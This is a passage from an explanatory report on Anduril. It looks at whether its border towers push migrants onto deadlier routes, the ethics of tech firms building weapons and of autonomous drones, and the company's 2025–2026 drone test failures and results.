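The figures can't rank the manufacturers either. Anduril's towers make up more than a third of the total, and about a tenth of the deaths within range of any tower were within range of one of Anduril's. But most of Anduril's towers were not there for the first half of the period, and the number of deaths within range also depends on each model's range and how many people cross nearby. Nobody has published how many people survived because a tower spotted them.

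### Do towers push people onto deadlier routes?

Roughly three-quarters of the remains in the investigation lay outside the advertised range of any mapped tower. Some of the dead may have been trying to avoid the towers. A group that knows where a tower stands can take a longer route through the mountains, but it may run out of water because it can't carry any extra.

Sam Chambers, a geographer at the University of Arizona, worked with Geoffrey Boyce and colleagues in 2019 to model how much energy a person would use to cross a busy corridor in southern Arizona. They compared the results with the positions of surveillance equipment and human remains. According to Coda Story, they found that surveillance forced migrants onto more dangerous routes, where they were more exposed to dehydration and heat. Chambers later mapped how far a young man could walk in different parts of the desert before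 heat and exertion put his life at risk, as described in Undark's *In the Sonoran Desert, GIS Helps to Map Migrant Deaths* (2021).

The 2019 study found a correlation, but the number of agents, the fences and the smugglers' methods also changed in those years. Boyce told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that deaths rose from 220 per 100,000 apprehensions in 2016 to 318 in 2020. That is a 45% increase, but the rate is hard to interpret because apprehensions go up and down with border policy. The study also covered older towers and sensors, since Anduril had barely started selling its own. Still, the mechanism is plausible and would apply to any tower that migrants know about.

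If people die because they are avoiding the towers, better technology could make things worse, since a more accurate tower with a longer range gives them a reason to take a longer detour. Along the coast, that would mean more hours at sea in an open boat. A more accurate tower would help when people die because a tower fails to see them, provided that an agent comes.

### The replies from CBP, Anduril and Schimpf

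Anduril told O'Donnell and Guo that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection. The hill near Gómez Hernández shows that the second point is correct. CBP's control of the towers is a good answer when an agent ignores an alert, but a poor one when software labels people as cattle, because Anduril supplies the labelling software on its towers.

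According to the GAO, the existing types of tower meet the programme's three main performance requirements, for detection, availability and data transmission. Its assessment gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many people a tower could miss and still pass. Testing for future deployments had not begun at the time of the assessment.

CBP's spokesman, Hilton Beckham, said the agency evaluates the towers on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. Border authorities blame smugglers for the deaths and say they need surveillance to find and save people, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*. CBP counted about 5,000 rescues on the south-west border in the year to September 2020, but that figure includes people agents found by other means, such as rescue beacons. In 2017 the GAO concluded that CBP still could not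 fully quantify the effect of its technology, despite having spent more than $1 billion since 2005, in a finding quoted by Criminal Legal News.

Supporters also say that a "virtual wall" is cheaper and more humane than a physical one, an argument that Reason sets out and rejects. The argument has some merit. Migrants die and break bones falling from the steel wall, a danger that Sentry towers don't pose, and the $1 billion for towers is small compared with the $46 billion cost of the whole "smart wall". But the argument assumes that the country chooses one or the other. *Trump administration’s $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the US-Mexico border* (Santana, 2026) reports that the government is building tall steel fencing and surveillance technology together.

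Schimpf has said very little about how the towers affect people. He has described Sentry as a response to an urgent problem that technology could solve, and has talked in detail about the engineering. He is not known to have responded publicly to the dispute in San Clemente, the indefinite storage of training data or the deaths near Anduril's towers. For weapons, he holds that the person who uses the system is responsible for its effects. At the border, that would make the Border Patrol responsible. According to O'Donnell and Guo, the agency does not formally investigate whether its surveillance should have detected the people who died.

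## Should technology companies be building weapons at all?

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against their company helping with software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google pulled out, as Fortune (2026) recounts. According to Arena Magazine, there was a "strict taboo" on defence work in Silicon Valley when Schimpf and his co-founders started Anduril in 2017. Anduril later joined Project Maven.

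Clarifai, a computer-vision company, also worked on Maven. Liz O'Sullivan ran the team there that collected and labelled images, and she told Angwin (2021) that the software failed in ways no human could have predicted, such as mistaking a baby for a bicycle, which nobody could explain. Her colleagues on the military contract worked behind a blocked window and stopped coming to lunch. O'Sullivan wrote an open letter asking Clarifai's chief executive to promise never to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. The company refused, and she quit in 2019 and began working with Stop Killer Robots.

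By December 2024 the taboo had weakened so much that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partnered with Anduril on counter-drone defence. Schimpf told George he was "incredibly proud of them". The Washington Post reported that month that some OpenAI employees had questioned the ethics of the deal in internal discussions.

Technology workers still object to some military work, but many of the arguments are now about its limits. In March 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic in its legal fight with the Pentagon, Fortune reported. OpenAI itself had reached an agreement with the Pentagon shortly before. It also joined a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that OpenAI limited its role to the voice control.

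### Who asked for these weapons?

The watchdog group Public Citizen warned of a "reckless, dangerous arms race" in a 2024 report on Replicator, a Pentagon programme to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people by fielding thousands of cheap drones. Savannah Wooten, who wrote the report, complained that the Pentagon would not say clearly whether the drones could kill without a person's authorisation, according to Common Dreams' *Report on US Killer Robots Warns of 'Reckless, Dangerous Arms Race'*.

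One hint Wooten gave about what the drones could do was a remark by Luckey, whose company was a Replicator supplier, that societies need a "warrior class" that is enthusiastic about violence. The remark is poor evidence of a drone's abilities, and Schimpf doesn't share the attitude. When Garfinkle (2026) asked him in *Inside Anduril* about weapons that had killed people, he said "I don't ever celebrate it".

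Anduril's sales method is a better example of a company creating demand than Replicator, because the Pentagon announced Replicator itself. Anduril builds a weapon and then has to persuade someone to buy it. Schimpf told George that this takes relationships in Congress, the Pentagon and the armed forces. The company looks for early adopters and uses them to build "momentum and advocacy in the government". Garfinkle reports that Schimpf generally handles the Democrats in Washington and Luckey the Republicans.

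Project Meridian, a Pentagon study that could benefit Anduril, gives Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich 120 days to map America's future wars, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Project Meridian*.

Building first benefits the public in one way, because if nobody wants a weapon, Anduril loses its own money. But it also gives the company and its investors a strong reason to make sure there is demand for the weapon.

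Schimpf answers the arms-race objection by arguing that rivals will not pause and that democracies should set the norms. He told George that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had reminded people that some leaders will use force if they think it will work. He is surely right that China would keep building drones if Anduril closed tomorrow. But an engineer in Shenzhen can make the same argument about Anduril, and the race will continue if both accept it.

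Treaties exist for this kind of problem, but one on autonomous weapons would be unusually hard to verify. Checking whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval is much harder than counting missiles, especially if an update could change that overnight. This gives Schimpf good reason to doubt that rivals would keep a promise. His point about norms has less support so far, since the United States helped block negotiations on binding rules in Geneva in November.

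### Does sparing soldiers make war more likely?

O'Sullivan worries that autonomous weapons would make it too easy for countries to go to war. A government that expects to lose machines instead of soldiers has less to fear from its voters.

Schimpf starts from the same premise. He told George that if the United States could say "I've reduced my political cost of engaging", this would be "a pretty good deterrent". An attacker who expects America to respond is less likely to attack. America could also give the weapons to allies, who could then defend themselves without American troops.

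If drones make war less politically damaging for a government, they can both deter attacks and lead to more wars. Suppose a government fights whenever it values a goal more than the political damage a war would do, and drones cut that damage from eight points to three. The government will now fight for goals it values at five points, which it wouldn't have done before. If those goals include defending an ally, a potential attacker may hold back, but if they also include overthrowing a weaker neighbour, there will be a war that would not otherwise have happened. Schimpf's deterrent works only because the government has become more willing to fight, so he can't claim that drones deter attacks while denying that they also raise the risk of such wars.

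The balance between the two effects depends partly on the weapon. An interceptor that protects a base makes defence cheaper and is of limited use for starting a war. A long-range missile such as Anduril's Barracuda can defend an ally or begin an attack. The balance also depends on who else has the technology, because cheap drones lower costs for aggressors too.

The 2026 war with Iran is a recent but imperfect test. In June, Schimpf made a point about supplies by saying that the United States and Israel had carried out about ten times as many strikes in the first month as in the whole Gulf War (Lazarus, 2026, *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the ‘new normal’*). America had fired about 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in four weeks, more than nine years' worth at its previous buying rate of about 90 a year.

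A Tomahawk puts no pilot at risk, and the scale of the bombing fits O'Sullivan's fear. But the bombing doesn't show that low risk to American troops caused the war, since the United States also fought Iraq in 1991 with hundreds of thousands of soldiers on the ground. The Strait of Hormuz was still blocked in June despite American firepower. Evidence for deterrence is harder to collect, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided not to make.

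Schimpf told Garfinkle he hopes that future wars will involve the "destruction of infrastructure, not killing". That would be better for soldiers, but civilians depend on all the new targets he listed in June: data centres, oil refineries and shipping lanes. A war that caused long power cuts but killed few soldiers might also be easier to start than one that killed many.

### Should engineers refuse?

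O'Sullivan holds engineers responsible for what they choose to arm. If something goes wrong, she told Angwin, "that's on us". But Schimpf told George it is "unethical to not apply these technologies to these problems", and that decisions this important should be made with the best tools from the best technologists.

An engineer who resigns will seldom stop a weapon from being built. Project Maven supports Schimpf on the practical effect of refusing, because the programme carried on without Google. The same thing happened faster in 2026, when Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon collapsed over the company's limits on autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Musk's xAI soon made their own deals.

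That doesn't settle whether the engineer should build it, because many people think it is wrong to take part in something harmful even if someone else would do it instead. O'Sullivan's demand was also narrower than a ban on military work. She told Angwin that campaigners did not want to outlaw rocket defences, which are stationary, closely supervised and not aimed at individuals. Much of OpenAI and Anduril's planned joint work might meet those criteria on a fixed base, but that is more doubtful on the vehicles that Schimpf also wants to equip.

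His argument also depends on the best technologists having some influence over what they build. A careful engineer makes a weapon safer only if the employer listens when the engineer says a design isn't ready. The same is true of a company and its customer, and Luckey has sided with the customer. In March 2026 he backed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation historically reserved for foreign adversaries. He said he would have gone further, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026).

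Luckey's reason is that elected governments, not contractors, should decide how the military uses technology. This is a good objection to a company that tries to run defence policy, but a weaker one to a company that declines a sale, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else and did. A judge blocked the designation later that month. Had it stood, engineers elsewhere would have learned that they could join the debate about responsible use only if they reached a conclusion the government accepted.

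### The failures of 2025

Even people who think technology companies should build weapons may doubt that they should build them like software. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) and Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, published within a day of each other at the end of November 2025, provided evidence for that doubt. These are the main incidents they described, with Anduril's explanations.

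| System | Place and date | What happened | Anduril's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter | Ukraine, from 2022 | Russian jamming disrupted many of the roughly 40 sent | Everyone had trouble with jamming, and a new model fixed the problems |
| Ghost X, the new model | Germany, January 2025 | One spun out of control and crashed near soldiers | A rotor fault, since fixed |
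| Lattice on drone boats | California, May 2025 | More than a dozen boats stopped during a Navy exercise | A software fault, fixed before testing resumed |
| Altius | Florida, November 2025 | One fell 8,000 feet into the ground, and another spiralled down in a separate test | Isolated examples among hundreds of tests |

The Journal also reported that a ground test damaged an engine on Fury and that an August test of the Anvil interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Reuters (2025) had already revealed in early October an Army memo that called a battlefield communication system by Anduril and Palantir "very high risk".

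Anduril's record in Ukraine is the most serious part of the criticism, though accounts conflict. The company sent about 100 Altius drones there in 2023. According to reports, they crashed and missed targets so often that Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them. Anduril says Ukraine still uses them, and Luckey has said they destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a later batch. Ukraine's armed forces keep the performance of their weapons secret.

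This information isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. Reuters could not find out how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril spokeswoman Shannon Prior said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not say how those flights had gone.

### "We do fail … a lot"

Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes at length from the company's published reply. Anduril said "we do fail … a lot", and that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year to find faults. After a launch tube recoiled dangerously in one Altius trial, engineers fixed the software and the drone flew two days later. Anduril admitted that Altius and Ghost had struggled in Ukraine early in the war, when jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of 10 to 15%. It cited the view that an "85 percent solution" now is better than a perfect one that arrives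 too late.

Much of this is reasonable, but trial and error is a better excuse for a prototype than for a product soldiers are already using. A company that never crashed a prototype would probably be testing too gently. Other drone makers have had accidents too, and Reuters has reported crashes and severed fingers at a rival start-up. But when the two drones crashed in Florida, Anduril had already described Altius as battle-ready and had been sending it to a war for more than two years.

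Schimpf's reply was blunter and less useful. In December 2025 he told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that established contractors were behind the bad news: "They should try to knock us down a peg, and they're gonna fight dirty". Competitors may well have helped to spread the stories, but their motives don't make a drone crash any less serious. Reuters had an Air Force test summary and interviews with more than a dozen people, including former Anduril staff.

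Five months later he gave Garfinkle a much better answer. He said Altius did not match Ukraine's needs because Anduril had designed it for launch from aircraft, which suits American forces fighting far from home. Ukraine needed a cheap drone that soldiers could launch from the ground and factories could make in large numbers. His explanation fits the hit rates. If one drone in ten gets through, an army needs ten drones for each hit, which it can afford only if they are very cheap.

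Schimpf also defended selling imperfect weapons. He asks customers whether they want a system as it is or would rather wait another year, and says they almost always take it now. He argues that hardware "takes some iteration" and that armies and engineers learn from using it. Anduril developed Ghost X partly this way, redesigning the aircraft with feedback from Ukrainian units.

### Results since then

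In March 2026, WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* described delays and accidents at the company's factories, including one in which a young engineer scorched his hand on a rocket igniter. Luckey dismissed some of WIRED's findings as "whining". In late June, a rocket motor exploded on a test stand in Mississippi without hurting anyone. According to four people cited in The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril’s Mississippi test site* (2026), Anduril had planned to start mass-producing these motors in July 2025 but had not done so a year later. Matt Grimm, the chief operating officer, said production was on schedule.

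Fury has gone better. It first flew 556 days after development began (Cushman, 2025, *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*), and by September 2026 it had flown alongside F-35 fighters. Although Fury was first meant for air combat, Anduril has also checked how bombs and missiles for ground targets fit on it, according to *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions* (D'Urso, 2026). However, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the company is still working towards demonstrating real teamwork between the drone and a crewed jet. The Air Force's order also doesn't settle whether Anduril's autonomy software works, because six other companies are competing to write the software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*).

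The Army's command system may be the strongest evidence for the fast method. Anduril said it had fixed the security holes within weeks, and the Army expanded its contract in September 2026. A combat record would be more convincing. Anduril's air defences were in use during the Iran war, but Schimpf told Garfinkle only that time would tell what the war meant for the company's technology.

An "85 percent solution" can mean very different things. If an interceptor stops 85 of 100 drones, the base is much safer than it was without one. If 15% of munitions are duds, the army has wasted some money. But if some of that 15% hit the wrong people, faster delivery doesn't make up for the harm to them. Hit rates and flight hours don't distinguish between these cases, and testers have to keep checking because the software is constantly updated.

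Fast development therefore needs more independent testing than slow development. But the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. That leaves more of this work to the manufacturers, who want to sell the weapons, and to the soldiers who use them first.

Those soldiers don't always have time to learn. Ukraine was already at war when the first Altius drones arrived, so its units could report faults and Anduril could send fixes. Taiwan's army told Reuters it had received 131 Anduril drones in 2025. If China invades, Taiwan may have only days to find out which of them work.
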